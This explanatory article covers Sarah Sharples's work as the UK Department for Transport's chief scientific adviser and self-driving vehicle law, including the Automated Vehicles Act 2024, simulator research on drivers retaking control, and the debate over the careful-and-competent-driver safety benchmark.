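# Sarah Sharples's scientific advice on self-driving vehicle safety at the Department for Transport

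## The adviser's job and the law's terms for self-driving

Sarah Sharples is a professor of human factors, the study of how people interact with machines and their surroundings. Designers use it to make systems safer. She was chief scientific adviser at the UK Department for Transport (DfT) from July 2021 to October 2025. Britain wrote its law on self-driving vehicles, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, during that time.

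That law relies on people as well as software. It allows for cars that drive themselves along part of a route and then hand the driving back to someone who has not been watching the road. That person must notice the request, work out what is happening and steer safely in the time available. Whether they can is a question about human attention rather than the car's cameras, so a human factors specialist has something to contribute that a vehicle engineer may not.

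The University of Nottingham, where Sharples had led research in transport, manufacturing and healthcare, seconded her to the department. She had been a member of DfT's Science Advisory Council, a panel of academics and industry experts, since 2017, as its chair noted in the *Science Advisory Council Annual Report 2020* (2021). DfT announced her successor in December 2025, in *Professor Patricia Thornley appointed as new DfT Chief Scientific Adviser*. Thornley, a specialist in sustainable energy, was then deputy chair of the Science Advisory Council. Sharples has since joined the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The government announced this in April 2026, in *Professor Sarah Sharples appointed to the Council for Science and Technology* (2026).

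### What the adviser does, and why so little of the advice is public

Most ministries have a chief scientific adviser. Under the government's *Guidance for government Chief Scientific Advisers and their Officials*, last updated in March 2025, the adviser should usually be a distinguished scientist or engineer from outside the civil service, and normally stays for three to five years. The adviser directly advises and challenges the Secretary of State, other ministers and officials, checks that the evidence behind a policy is sound, and oversees the department's expert committees. At DfT, the adviser is also responsible for the department's Science Plan, according to the official profile *Professor Sarah Sharples*.

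The adviser does not decide policy. Lord Krebs, who chaired a House of Lords inquiry into these posts, repeated the usual formula, "scientists advise and Ministers decide", in an October 2012 debate recorded in Hansard's *Chief Scientific Advisers* (2012). He added that ministers who override the evidence should admit it and give their reasons. Similarly, under the current guidance, departments should publish evidence as soon as possible and publicly explain their decisions, particularly those that appear to go against scientific advice.

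Advisers vary a good deal in how close they get to decisions, so the job title alone is little guide to their influence. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government Chief Scientific Adviser and departmental Chief Scientific Advisers* (2025) records evidence that several serving advisers, not including Sharples, gave to MPs in January 2025. Tamsin Mather, who was covering half of the vacant post at the Ministry of Defence, preferred "critical friend" to the older "licensed dissident", and told the MPs that advisers had at times given uncomfortable advice. Mather had not met a minister in nearly four months in the role, and had not asked to. Lucy Chappell, at the health department, had seen the Secretary of State the week before.

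The guidance does not declare the advice secret either, but under it an adviser with concerns about a department's science should raise them through internal channels first and then, if necessary, with the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, who heads the network of departmental advisers. Some advisers have preferred to work this way. In the 2012 debate Lord Jenkin of Roding quoted David MacKay, then adviser at the energy department, who had once spoken freely in public but had come to press such views inside the department instead, to keep ministers' confidence. Jenkin attributed the change to a reprimand MacKay received from the department's most senior official for giving a Lords committee candid evidence on nuclear research. Several scientific bodies told the Lords inquiry that advisers should air disagreements openly. The government replied that disagreement was not a significant problem.

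The episode is old and concerns another ministry, so it proves nothing about Sharples. But it shows why an adviser might choose to be frank only in private, and why a thin public record is not evidence that an adviser has stayed silent.

The council's work is easier to follow because DfT publishes its minutes and position statements. In a foreword to the *Science Advisory Council Annual Report 2021* (2022), Sharples wrote that the council adds to the challenge and advice the adviser provides. The council's advice is independent, though, and the same report carries a notice that it does not represent the positions of DfT or its ministers. A council statement from the years when Sharples was a member is therefore evidence of what the group agreed, which may differ from what Sharples would have written alone, while a DfT decision is evidence of what ministers chose. Agreement between Sharples,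 the council and ministers is not enough to establish who persuaded whom.

### Who runs the self-driving programme

The government's Connected and Automated Mobility (CAM) programme covers funding, research and regulation for self-driving vehicles and for "connected" ones, which exchange data with each other or with the road network. The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles runs the programme. In the council's 2020 report, the Department for Transport (DfT) described the Centre as a joint unit of DfT and the business ministry of the time. The Centre's officials, rather than the chief scientific adviser, develop the policy.

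Much of that policy began outside government. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend legal reforms, spent four years reviewing the rules for automated vehicles. They made 75 recommendations in January 2022. The government responded that August in a policy paper, *Connected and Automated Mobility 2025*, promising new safety requirements and a clear statement of who is responsible for what. The Act became law in May 2024.

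The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles has its own Expert Advisory Panel, separate from DfT's Science Advisory Council, for outside advice on putting the Act into practice. Its ten listed members include a chief constable, the heads of road safety bodies and John McDermid, a software safety specialist, but not Sharples. The panel aims to meet every quarter under Chatham House rules, which let people use what they hear without revealing who said it. Members may not pass its papers beyond their own organisations, so here too outsiders cannot read the advice.

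The membership also makes credit harder to assign. Siddartha Khastgir, who works on automated vehicle safety at the University of Warwick, sits on both the panel and the council. Catherine Harvey, another panel member, is deputy head of the Human Factors Research Group at Nottingham. Any of several people could have raised a point about human attention with the Centre, so its appearance in a policy document is weak evidence that Sharples put it there.

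### What counts as self-driving

Under section 1 of the Act, a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if its maker intends one of its features to let it travel autonomously, and if it can in fact do so safely and legally. Each of those words has a definition:

- *Autonomously* means that equipment controls the vehicle's motion, and that no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention.
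- *Safely* means to an acceptably safe standard. In judging this, the Secretary of State must have particular regard to a Statement of Safety Principles, a document whose aims include safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers.
- *Legally* means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction.

Under the second half of the first definition, a system that steers, brakes and accelerates well still fails the test if its safety depends on somebody watching the road. Such a system is driver assistance, and the person in the driving seat remains the driver, who is responsible at all times and must keep watching. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) explain that a driver who wrongly believes the car can drive itself may stop paying attention when it is unsafe to do so. The Act therefore makes it an offence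 for a business to market driver assistance to the public in terms that could cause that confusion. Manufacturers and academics often use a scale of six levels of automation instead, but POST, Parliament's science and technology office, pointed out in 2024 that the Act does not use it.

A car passes the test for particular places and conditions, so it might qualify only on motorways in daylight. The authorisation must specify where and when each feature may operate, and which of two modes it uses.

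A *user-in-charge* feature drives for part of a journey and needs a person on board who can drive the rest. DfT's example is a "motorway chauffeur". A *no-user-in-charge* feature can manage an entire journey without anybody aboard who is able to take over, as on a self-driving airport shuttle bus. (The legal definition of a no-user-in-charge journey is slightly wider, and covers any trip on which such a feature is engaged at any point.)

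Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", an organisation with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test. The Department for Transport describes this entity in the notes as responsible for the way the vehicle drives. No-user-in-charge journeys also need a licensed operator, who must detect and respond to problems during the journey. The Secretary of State cannot penalise the entity for an infraction caused wholly by the operator's failure to follow the licensing rules.

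The law changes the kind of responsibility as well as who bears it. A human who drives badly may face prosecution. When an automated vehicle does something that would be an offence if a person were in control, the Secretary of State can use civil sanctions to make the entity prevent a repeat, compensate or otherwise make amends to road users, or pay a financial penalty. The Secretary of State can also suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Companies can be criminally liable too, but mainly for withholding or misrepresenting safety information.

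None of this was in operation by the middle of 2026. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, as updated to 12 June 2026, still labelled all of Part 1 "prospective", including the test and the power to authorise vehicles. The journey below follows the Act as Parliament passed it.

### One motorway journey

Suppose a commuter owns a car with an authorised motorway chauffeur system. On the way to the motorway, the commuter drives as usual and is responsible for everything the car does.

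When the commuter switches the feature on on the motorway, they become the user-in-charge, meaning someone who is in the vehicle and in position to control it but is not controlling it. Under Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), a user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives. If the car speeds or cuts in on a lorry, the authorities must take the matter up with the self-driving entity. The commuter loses this immunity by deliberately tampering with the equipment so that the feature works on the wrong road, but not merely by using it there.

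The user-in-charge is still responsible for other duties, such as insurance, roadworthiness, tolls and children's seatbelts. According to DfT's notes, they need not monitor the road but must stay awake, remain in the driving seat and keep off a mobile phone, so that they are ready to drive if needed.

Some miles later the car approaches the end of the stretch that it can handle, and issues a *transition demand*: a request that the commuter take control by the end of a set period. If the rules for a vehicle require it to be able to make such demands, section 7 obliges the Secretary of State to set requirements designed to secure, as far as is reasonably practicable, five things:

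1. Anyone who might legally be the user-in-charge can perceive the demand, with particular regard to disabled people.
2. The period is long enough for the person to prepare to take control, and then to take it.
3. The vehicle continues to drive itself safely and legally throughout the period.
4. The vehicle gives a further alert when the period ends.
5. The vehicle deals safely with the situation if the person has not taken over by then.

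The Act leaves "long enough" to the detailed rules and gives no figure in seconds. Any sensible figure has to rest on research into how quickly people regain control and how well they then drive. The second condition at least separates getting ready from grasping the wheel, a distinction that a rule based on reaction time alone would miss.

The immunity continues during this period. If the commuter takes over in time, they become the driver again and are responsible for the driving from then on. The law gives them some protection in the first moments. Suppose the car drifts too close to a barrier just before the handover and hits it just after. The commuter commits no offence if the collision results from what the car did earlier, unless they also contributed to it by driving, after the handover, less well than one could reasonably expect of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances.

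If the commuter does not respond, the car gives its further alert, and the immunity ends when the period does. From then on, the law treats the commuter as the driver, even though the car may still be steering. This is the harshest part of the scheme, because a person may fail to respond out of confusion rather than carelessness. But the commuter keeps the immunity if the car did not issue the demand according to the rules, or if an offence results from the car's own failure to deal safely with an unresponsive person, in breach of the fifth requirement.

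To claim immunity in court, the commuter would have to prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and that no valid transition period had already run out. A commuter who argues that the car failed to cope after the deadline would need only to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution would then have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. In either case, much would probably depend on the car's record of when it issued the demand and when, if ever, the commuter took the wheel.

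## 2016 to 2020: evidence on drivers taking back control

Sharples had publicly raised the problem of handing control back to the driver well before she became chief scientific adviser. On 22 November 2016 she gave evidence to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's inquiry into autonomous vehicles. She was then a professor at Nottingham and a non-executive director of the Transport Systems Catapult, an innovation centre that had just demonstrated automated vehicles to the public. She held no post at DfT and did not join its Science Advisory Council until the following year, so she was giving her own views as an academic.

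### Three concerns about the person in the driving seat

Sharples started with workload, according to the Select Committee on Science and Technology's *Corrected oral evidence* (2016). She told the peers that people perform best with a moderate amount to do and badly with too much or too little, though the best level is hard to identify. Driving is demanding, but if a machine takes over most of it, the driver may have too little to do to stay alert and may still have to respond to an emergency.

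Her second concern was *situation awareness*, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what comes next. Air traffic controllers need it to work out where an aircraft will be in a few minutes. A driver who has been reading has lost it and must rebuild it quickly when the car returns to manual control.

The third was that skills fade when people stop using them. On this point, Sharples recommended Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial process control, and promised to send the committee the reference. Bainbridge argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and little support. The operator's two remaining jobs are to monitor the system and to take over when it goes wrong.

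People are poorly suited to both jobs. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) uses Bainbridge's definition of an irony as a solution that makes a problem bigger. It applies this to monitoring, where a company installs a machine because it does the job more reliably or cheaply than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. Sharples made a similar point about cars, in which a human must supervise technology that is faster and more precise than human senses. Boredom makes this worse. In a passage quoted in *Ironies of automation* (2020), a later commentary with the same title as her own paper, Bainbridge wrote that people can watch for rare faults for only about half an hour, so an automatic alarm has to do it instead. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until nobody can recover the situation.

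*The Ironies of Automation* (Human Factors 101, 2020) explains that people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling, and that their physical skills deteriorate while they are monitoring. They also tend to have to take over when the machine has met something it cannot handle.

The Automated Vehicles Act removes the first of these jobs, since the user-in-charge only has to watch for the car's request to take over. This makes the second job harder, because the user-in-charge may have stopped paying attention to the traffic.

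### What drivers did in the Nottingham simulator

Lord Mair, a civil engineer on the committee who also chaired DfT's Science Advisory Council, asked Sharples what researchers knew about handing control back to a human. She described a very small study that her colleague Gary Burnett had led that summer with the university's own money. Volunteers came to a driving simulator on five days and treated each session as a 30-minute motorway commute. Two or three minutes in, they switched on what they understood to be a fully autonomous mode.

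The drivers soon trusted the automation. They read emails, adjusted their seats to watch films and put on their reading glasses. On the fourth day the simulator issued an emergency request to take over within a few seconds. The drivers had not been checking the display that would have alerted them. Sharples said they panicked a bit and went straight for the steering wheel and accelerator, with no time to take their glasses off.

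The glasses illustrate her point about situation awareness, because somebody wearing them can have both hands on the wheel and still see the road poorly. Sharples did not propose a number of seconds for taking back control, and concluded only that researchers needed to find out how much time is realistic and what information drivers need beforehand.

*How will drivers interact with vehicles of the future?* (Burnett, Large and Salanitri, 2019) reports a larger version, run for the RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity. The researchers recruited 52 experienced drivers, mostly university staff and postgraduates, but three dropped out with simulator sickness. The other 49 made the same simulated commute at the same time on five consecutive weekdays. They drove manually at the start and end, and could use automation for about 20 minutes on a dual carriageway in between. The researchers warned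 them that they might have to resume control, "given appropriate notice", but let them bring and do whatever they liked.

On a normal day, the car gave a "prepare to drive" warning 60 seconds before the handover and an instruction to take control ten seconds before it. On the Thursday, simulated fog disabled the sensors mid-journey, and drivers had only ten seconds' notice.

More than 80% of participants used a smartphone, and up to a quarter read books or papers. One slept on the Wednesday and two on the Friday. Their behaviour in routine handovers changed over the week:

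| | Monday | Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Share of automated driving time spent looking at the road | about a third | under 20% |
| Drivers looking at the road when control passed to them | 45% | 80% |
| Drivers visibly startled by the handover | 53% | 12% |
| Drivers who looked down to find the pedals | 57% | 44% |
| Drivers still using or packing away their things after the warning | 14 | 17 |
| Average time from warning to both hands on the wheel | 16 seconds | 20 seconds |

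Practice helped, since by Friday most drivers were looking ahead at the right moment and few were startled. But they had also learned how long they could delay taking control. Some used the minute's warning to finish a message, and on Friday four drivers took more than a minute to put both hands on the wheel, up from two on Monday.

The drivers steered poorly at first. On the Monday, after a minute's warning, the average driver drifted more than two metres left of the lane's centre within about three seconds, enough to cross the line. The average driver was still out of the lane ten seconds after taking over, and stayed in it only on the Thursday and Friday.

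Surprisingly, drivers steered most steadily that week after the emergency. Burnett and colleagues suspected that the urgent alarm had sharpened drivers' attention. They may be right, but the experiment cannot isolate the alarm's effect, because every participant met the emergency on the same day, after three days of practice, and the fog made them slow down. The same drivers had also held their lane and speed more steadily when driving by hand earlier that day.

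The team also tested two kinds of help. Half the participants received only an instruction to take control, while the others first saw animated guidance to check for hazards, with a countdown. In the emergency, more than a third of the guided drivers checked both side mirrors, while almost nobody in the other group checked either. Separately, some drivers had a display showing the condition of the car's sensors. They had one hand on the wheel and had glanced at the road 2.1 seconds sooner than those without it. Neither kind of help made the driving steadier afterwards.

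The participants' average age was 32, traffic was sparse at the emergency handover, and nobody had to change lane. Participants also faced no real danger in the simulator, which may explain some of their casualness. Sharples had told the Lords that simulators are good at comparing one set-up with another. By that reasoning, the difference in mirror checks is firmer evidence than the two-metre drift, which might be larger or smaller in a real car.

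A third experiment in the series added a passenger. Large, Harvey and Burnett (2024), in *How Will Drivers and Passengers Interact in Future Automated Vehicles?*, put 18 pairs of people through three simulated journeys, the last with an unexpected emergency handover. The pairs played cards and chess or solved crosswords together, and some drivers missed their exit on the first journey, apparently because they were absorbed in a game. Passengers helped with matters such as speed and steering in routine handovers, and in the emergency they talked more about which lane to be in and how far away the exit was. Drivers said afterwards that they were highly confident in their ability to take over, even though some had missed their exit.

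All of this work comes from one research group. The results are consistent, but they do not independently confirm what Sharples said in 2016.

### How far the transition demand meets these concerns

The Act's rules on the transition demand should prevent the worst problem seen in the simulator, where control passed to the driver when the countdown ended, even if they had not yet taken hold of the wheel. An authorised car will have to keep driving safely throughout the transition period and then deal safely with a person who has not responded.

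The rules offer less protection to a driver who responds promptly but is not ready. None of the Act's five requirements makes the car check that the driver understands the traffic before it gives up control. Burnett and colleagues suggested that future cars may need to test a driver's steering and visual scanning first, and the detailed rules could include such a check. Without one, a commuter could take the wheel with reading glasses on, end the transition in time, and be responsible for everything the car does from then on, including during the seconds when the average participant left the lane.

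Giving drivers longer to take back control would help only up to a point. Natasha Merat, a human factors professor at Leeds who gave evidence alongside Sharples, told the Select Committee on Science and Technology that every manufacturer wanted to know how long drivers need, and that the answer depends heavily on the situation and the car's speed. The Nottingham results show that people do not necessarily use extra time to get ready. The mirror checks suggest that what the car tells them to do with the time also matters.

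DfT expects a user-in-charge to stay awake and not use a mobile phone. The participants were not given these rules, so their behaviour is not evidence that drivers would break them. Still, in a foreword to the 2019 study, the RAC Foundation's director, Steve Gooding, doubted that it would be safe to simply advise people to stay awake and alert. Some participants fell asleep on a 20-minute stretch of road, and real motorway journeys are often much longer.

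The experiments did not test the gradual loss of skill that worried Sharples. Participants drove manually twice a day all week, and they struggled to readjust to the wheel and pedals after a short break. Somebody who had let the car do nearly all the motorway driving for five years might do considerably worse.

### Road trials and a different driving test

Lord Mair asked whether researchers should study handovers in real vehicles as well. Sharples recommended using both simulators and real vehicles, because simulators let researchers stage dangerous situations but only full-scale trials can show how a technology works in its real surroundings and how the public responds to it. Her example was *Pokémon Go*, the smartphone game that drew crowds into the streets in 2016. She said Nottingham colleagues had tested similar games in towns a decade earlier and had identified several of the same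 issues. She also cited encouraging early data on public attitudes from the Catapult's demonstration, though she was a director of the Catapult and so not a neutral source.

Sharples wanted the driving test to keep examining control skills, because even a fully automated car should allow for the driver having to take over. She thought the test could also cover what different kinds of automated vehicle can do and how they will behave. Pilots learn each model of aircraft they fly, but Sharples did not suggest a test with every new car. She did think a refresher might be useful for people who, like her, had passed long ago. She reasoned that drivers act on a mental picture of how the vehicle works, and that this picture is getting vaguer because modern cars give few clues. Her first car had a choke, which taught her something about how fuel reached the engine.

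Merat focused more on the manufacturers, whose systems all switch on and off differently, and called for common standards. The two proposals are compatible, and a test would be much easier to write if the cars' systems worked the same way. The 2019 study gives some support to training, since drivers improved within a week. But they improved by repeating handovers, and a few theory questions about automation would not give a learner that practice.

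### The council's statement on vehicles with no driver

Another witness at the 2016 hearing, the transport consultant Andy Graham, doubted that handovers were worth having. He thought the business case for very high levels of automation depended on the car never handing control back to the driver, because otherwise nobody under 17 could use the car alone and older people might find it much less attractive.

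The Science Advisory Council discussed self-driving vehicles with several outside experts on 20 November 2019 and finalised a position statement in June 2020. The Department for Transport published the statement in the council's annual report for that year. The statement covers only "highly automated road passenger services", which carry people without a driver or a user-in-charge, so it gives no advice on transition demands. The council's task was to consider how people with diverse physical, sensory and cognitive needs could safely use such vehicles or share the road with them.

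The council thought passengers and other road users would have to believe that self-driving vehicles were "considerably safer" than those with a human driver, and that statistically safer journeys alone would not be enough. Its reasons were that passengers lose personal control and that there is no longer a human driver to hold accountable. It also feared that one or a few bad incidents could badly undermine trust.

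This is a judgement about public confidence, and the council put no figure on "considerably". It listed the level of risk that the public would accept among the questions still needing research. Convincing people that a vehicle is much safer also differs from making it so, because a regulator could demand a large margin of safety and still face a distrustful public, or win trust with good publicity and a small margin. The statement does not say whether the law should aim for public confidence or actual safety.

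Developers train and test their systems on recorded encounters with other road users, and the council noted that many recordings come from particular parts of the United States. Habits such as jaywalking and making eye contact with drivers vary from place to place, and people with reduced mobility are often missing from the data. Small companies struggle to get enough data. The council therefore asked government to consider how it could help to produce large, varied datasets and make them widely available, including safety-critical data from vehicles already in service. It wanted this done without harming companies' commercial position, but it also saw a strong argument that what a vehicle's software learns from experience should not belong to its owner alone. These aims conflict, and the council did not explain how to reconcile them.

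It also advised government to fund trials in more complex settings that would safely expose the public to the technology more often, each with a plan for evaluating the results and sharing the data. It called for a "frank and open discussion" with the public about risks as well as benefits, starting from people's existing needs. Some evidence supported this advice. Findings on older people's trust in automated vehicles were mixed, but in some studies trust rose to high levels when people experienced the vehicles with accurate, continuing feedback about what the vehicle was doing. Other recommendations covered older people, rural communities, research into why road users behave as they do, and lessons from abroad.

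Parts of the statement resemble what Sharples had told the Lords. In 2016 she had argued for full-scale trials. She had also been surprised that Volvo meant its automated cars to look like ordinary ones, because she thought pedestrians deserved the chance to make an informed judgement. The council later held that highly automated vehicles must be clearly distinguishable. But the statement is collective and does not list who drafted it or who attended the November meeting. Sharples was a member at the time but may not have attended. She sent apologies for the next meeting, in March 2020, when members approved the November minutes.

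The Department for Transport said the advice supported the work of the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles and helped "give direction to policy thinking" after a Law Commissions consultation on driverless passenger services. The department credited the council as a whole and did not identify any decision that changed as a result.

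## 2021 to 2024: choosing the safety standard

The Science Advisory Council had expected the public to want driverless vehicles to be "considerably safer" than human drivers, but did not specify how much safer. Sharples became DfT's chief scientific adviser a year later, in July 2021. By the time the Automated Vehicles Act passed in May 2024, ministers had chosen the careful and competent human driver as the benchmark instead.

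### A question the Law Commissions left to ministers

During their four-year review, the Law Commissions consulted on several possible safety thresholds but left the choice to ministers. They concluded that an acceptable level of safety depends on how much risk the public will accept, which makes it essentially a political question. They also thought there was no single or easy test of whether a vehicle had reached that level. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicles* (2024), the government's response to its own later consultation, summarises the Commissions' reasoning.

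A chief scientific adviser can use research to estimate how often a vehicle will crash, but cannot use it to settle how many crashes are tolerable in exchange for the benefits. The adviser can still tell ministers whether their preferred benchmark can be measured and what it leaves out.

### The "safety ambition" of August 2022

In the Department for Transport's 2022 policy paper *Connected & Automated Mobility 2025* (CAM 2025), ministers proposed that self-driving vehicles should be as safe as a competent and careful human driver, since the law already expects human drivers to be both. They called this a "safety ambition" and invited comments for eight weeks.

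Such a driver is safer than the average one, because the average includes people who are tired, distracted, drunk or on drugs. A few bad drivers can greatly raise the average crash rate. Suppose 100 people all drive the same distance. Ninety of them cause one crash each per million miles, and the other ten, who often drive drunk or exhausted, cause 11 each. The average is two. A car that only matched the average would crash twice as often as the 90 careful drivers, so most people who switched to it would make the roads more dangerous.

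Some respondents to the consultation wanted a much higher standard than this, including an end to all deaths and serious injuries. The Department for Transport (DfT) replied that a higher standard at this stage could hold the technology back and sacrifice safety improvements. It noted that 1,711 people had died on Britain's roads in 2022, and that human error had contributed to 88% of recorded collisions in 2020. DfT also thought the public would not accept a lower standard. It left open raising the standard as the technology improves.

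Government testers cannot try out every situation that a car might meet. The benchmark would still apply in untested situations, and the company responsible for the self-driving feature could face sanctions if its vehicles fell below it. DfT called this a "safety backstop". One respondent objected that the careful and competent standard, which comes from criminal law, is materially lower than the civil standard for the safety of consumer products. DfT answered that product safety law would continue to apply, and that the benchmark was a minimum for driving performance.

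CAM 2025 came with £100 million of new research and development funding, £34 million from DfT and £66 million from the business ministry. Only part of this was for developing a system to check the technology's safety. The funding was also for bringing the technology to market, and more than £60 million was to encourage private investment, with £40 million for deploying services and £20 million for the supply chain.

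### A warning about averages

On the day ministers published CAM 2025, the UK government also published *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022), advice that the officials running the CAM programme had commissioned from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), the government's expert body on trustworthy uses of data and AI. The CDEI thought no benchmark of this kind was likely to end the argument. It held that the question "how safe is safe enough?" has no empirically verifiable answer. It also warned that even a clear improvement in average safety would not earn public trust if people blamed crashes on "faceless technology companies" or lax regulation rather than on fallible drivers.

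The CDEI based this on studies of how people perceive risk, which consistently find that the public magnifies dangers that seem new, uncontrolled, catastrophic and artificial. People in a self-driving car give up control, much as they do on a train or an aircraft. The CDEI suggested that if the public came to see the cars that way, people could expect them to be 100 times safer than cars with human drivers.

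That figure is a conditional estimate and does not come from asking the British public. Participants in research by Ed Houghton of DG Cities said the cars would need to be twice or ten times as safe before they would use them over the longer term. The range from two to 100 suggests that people have no settled number. Their answers may also not predict their behaviour well, since drivers in the Nottingham simulator trusted the automation within days, although they were in no real danger.

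An average can also hide differences in risk between groups. The CDEI warned that some groups might become much safer while others saw no benefit or faced new hazards, the BBC's *Driverless cars* reported. Wheelchair users, for example, may be underrepresented in the data that developers use to train the software, so a car could endanger them even if it saved many motorists and had an excellent overall safety record.

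The CDEI wanted a carefully managed introduction, so that a tolerable level of risk could become clear over time, and a committee of experts and lay members to advise regulators. It did not propose an alternative number. Jack Stilgoe of University College London, one of the CDEI's two named expert contributors, suggested to the BBC that how safe the cars should be was a democratic decision, and the Law Commissions had said much the same. But the CDEI's warning applies to any standard, including the careful and competent one, whoever chooses it.

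### The Turing Lecture

Sharples gave a public lecture, "Where next for self-driving vehicles?", at the Royal Institution in London on 27 September 2022, more than two weeks before the consultation closed. More than 140 people attended in person and 530 online. According to the University of Edinburgh's *The Turing Lectures*, the announced questions were what role science has in the move to self-driving vehicles, how to turn research into policy and legislation quickly, and how to make sure the vehicles benefit individuals, society and the economy. The Royal Institution also advertised a discussion of the measures needed to ensure safety and accountability.

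*The Turing Lectures*, a page in the course directory Class Central, lists a recording on the YouTube channel of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. Sharples answered more of the audience's questions in the institute's podcast *Where next for self-driving vehicles?* (2023). The announcements show that DfT's adviser was discussing the subject in public while DfT was consulting on it. They do not mention the safety ambition, and the list of questions does not show whether she thought the proposed standard was the right one.

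### MPs ask for a higher bar

In September 2023 the House of Commons Transport Committee's *Self-driving vehicles* called the government's safety ambition "too weak and too vague" and asked for a clearer and more demanding threshold.

Even supporters complained that the standard was vague. David Wong of the Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, the car industry's trade body, agreed with the ambition but said the standard lacked a clear legal meaning. Siddartha Khastgir, the Warwick safety researcher, thought engineers would struggle to turn such an abstract idea into something they could build. When the MPs asked for a definition, Claire Wren, a DfT official, said that such a driver would keep to the speed limit, stop at red lights and leave enough room when passing cyclists.

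Wren's answer describes good conduct, but the ambition refers to a level of safety. A car might obey every rule and still brake so unexpectedly that other drivers run into the back of it. DfT later described its approach as "outcome-based", which suggests that results matter more than conduct, but it also accepted that comparing a machine with human behaviour was difficult. Officials only started to settle how to measure the standard in 2025.

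The committee doubted the government's premise that self-driving cars would be safer than human drivers. It thought optimistic predictions often assumed widespread use that was decades away, or relied on claims about human error that ignored other risks. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents and the Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety (PACTS), a road safety charity, had told the MPs that a collision involving human error often has other causes too. PACTS gave poor road design, poor vehicle design and difficult conditions as examples. Replacing the driver would leave those causes in place, so DfT's 88% figure for collisions involving human error is not the share that self-driving cars could prevent.

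The government rejected the criticism in November 2023. Highways News quotes its reply in *Government rejects claims driverless safety rules are “too weak and too vague”*. Ministers repeated that too high a standard could stifle the technology and "needlessly delay near-term safety improvements". They answered the charge of vagueness by promising detailed and verifiable technical requirements and a statutory Statement of Safety Principles.

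The government's own evidence weakens the argument that a stricter standard would delay safety benefits. Jesse Norman, the minister responsible, had told the House of Commons Transport Committee that these benefits start to appear when 30% or 40% of the cars in a given setting are driving themselves. CAM 2025 forecast only that 40% of new cars could have self-driving features by 2035, and most cars on the road are not new. If both figures are right, self-driving cars would save few lives in their first few years, so a stricter standard in those years would sacrifice little. The government could still argue that a stricter standard would drive developers away and so postpone the larger benefits, but that argument is more about investment than near-term safety.

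Nick Reed, a transport consultant who had given evidence to the MPs, thought the promised technical requirements were a challenging but necessary step. In a comment reproduced by Highways News, he wrote that even if the cars proved as safe as a careful driver, the public might not accept the types of crash they had. The government did not persuade the House of Commons Transport Committee, whose chair, Iain Stewart, welcomed the new Bill but remained concerned that the ambition might prove too weak and too vague.

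### The driver after the handover

The MPs also concluded that drivers would get less practice, and would then have to take back control in difficult circumstances with little notice. The MPs asked for a strategy on the future of human driving, including possible changes to the driving test. Sharples had raised the same problems with the Lords in 2016, but the MPs drew on other witnesses, including the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents. By 2023 the concern was common among road safety specialists.

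The witnesses did not agree on how much notice drivers need. The government had earlier proposed at least ten seconds for a transition demand, and the Law Commissions had said this "may be adequate". Drivers in the Nottingham simulator also got ten seconds when fog disabled the car's sensors. Khastgir told the House of Commons Transport Committee that researchers had suggested anything from two to 40 seconds. Reed wanted the car to monitor the person in the driving seat to confirm they were ready, and to be able to manage if they were not.

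Norman thought driving skills were unlikely to decline in the short term, while people used self-driving only on major roads, but said the government would have to monitor them. In its November reply, the government said it was already considering drivers' education, training and licensing needs.

The careful and competent standard tests how well the car drives itself, so it is little help in cases like those of the Nottingham participants who drifted out of their lane after the car had stopped driving.

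### From ambition to Act

Norman had told the MPs in May 2023 that he wanted to put the standard into primary legislation, but feared this would make it harder to raise later. He mentioned, as one alternative, announcing it in a minister's speech, which the department could then update.

Parliament compromised by setting the benchmark in the Act and leaving the detail to a Statement of Safety Principles, which ministers can revise without a new Act. Section 2 requires the Secretary of State to publish the statement. One of its aims must be that Britain's roads are safer with authorised vehicles than they would be without them. Another must be that the vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which the Act words as "equivalent to, or higher than" those drivers' level of safety.

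PACTS (2024) said that the wording about careful and competent drivers came from a House of Lords amendment and set a high bar. The Transport Committee had cited the charity among the witnesses who wanted a more demanding target. The words "or higher than" make clear that the benchmark is a minimum, which DfT said it had always intended, but they do not require anyone to aim higher.

PACTS also paraphrased the amendment as saying that vehicles "must achieve" this level of safety, which is a little too strong. Section 2 places the duty on the Secretary of State, who writes the principles. The standard applies to vehicles only indirectly, through the Secretary of State having regard to those principles when deciding whether a vehicle is safe enough to authorise.

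DfT did not publish the results of its 2022 consultation until 9 May 2024, less than two weeks before the Bill became law. Of the 66 responses clear enough to classify, DfT judged 56% supportive, 39% unsupportive and 5% neutral. None of the unsupportive respondents called the safety ambition too strict, and some had read it as less strict than ministers intended. Respondents were self-selected and included only one disability group, so the figures don't show what the wider public would accept. DfT said it was keeping the ambition on the basis of the responses. But ministers had already defended it to the Transport Committee six months earlier, and the consultation seems mainly to have confirmed their choice.

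No parliamentary evidence or official paper from 2021 to 2025 appears to record Sharples's own advice on the standard or the Bill. DfT's witnesses at the Transport Committee on 17 May 2023 were Norman and Wren, according to the UK Parliament transcript. Sharples may have advised ministers privately, and may have argued for this standard, a stricter one or none in particular.

### The Hawksley lecture

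Sharples set out her thinking on automation at much greater length in the Thomas Hawksley lecture on 11 December 2024, nearly seven months after the Act became law. The Institution of Mechanical Engineers held the lecture in partnership with PACTS. The journalist Joseph Flaig reported on it in *Automation for a safer world*.

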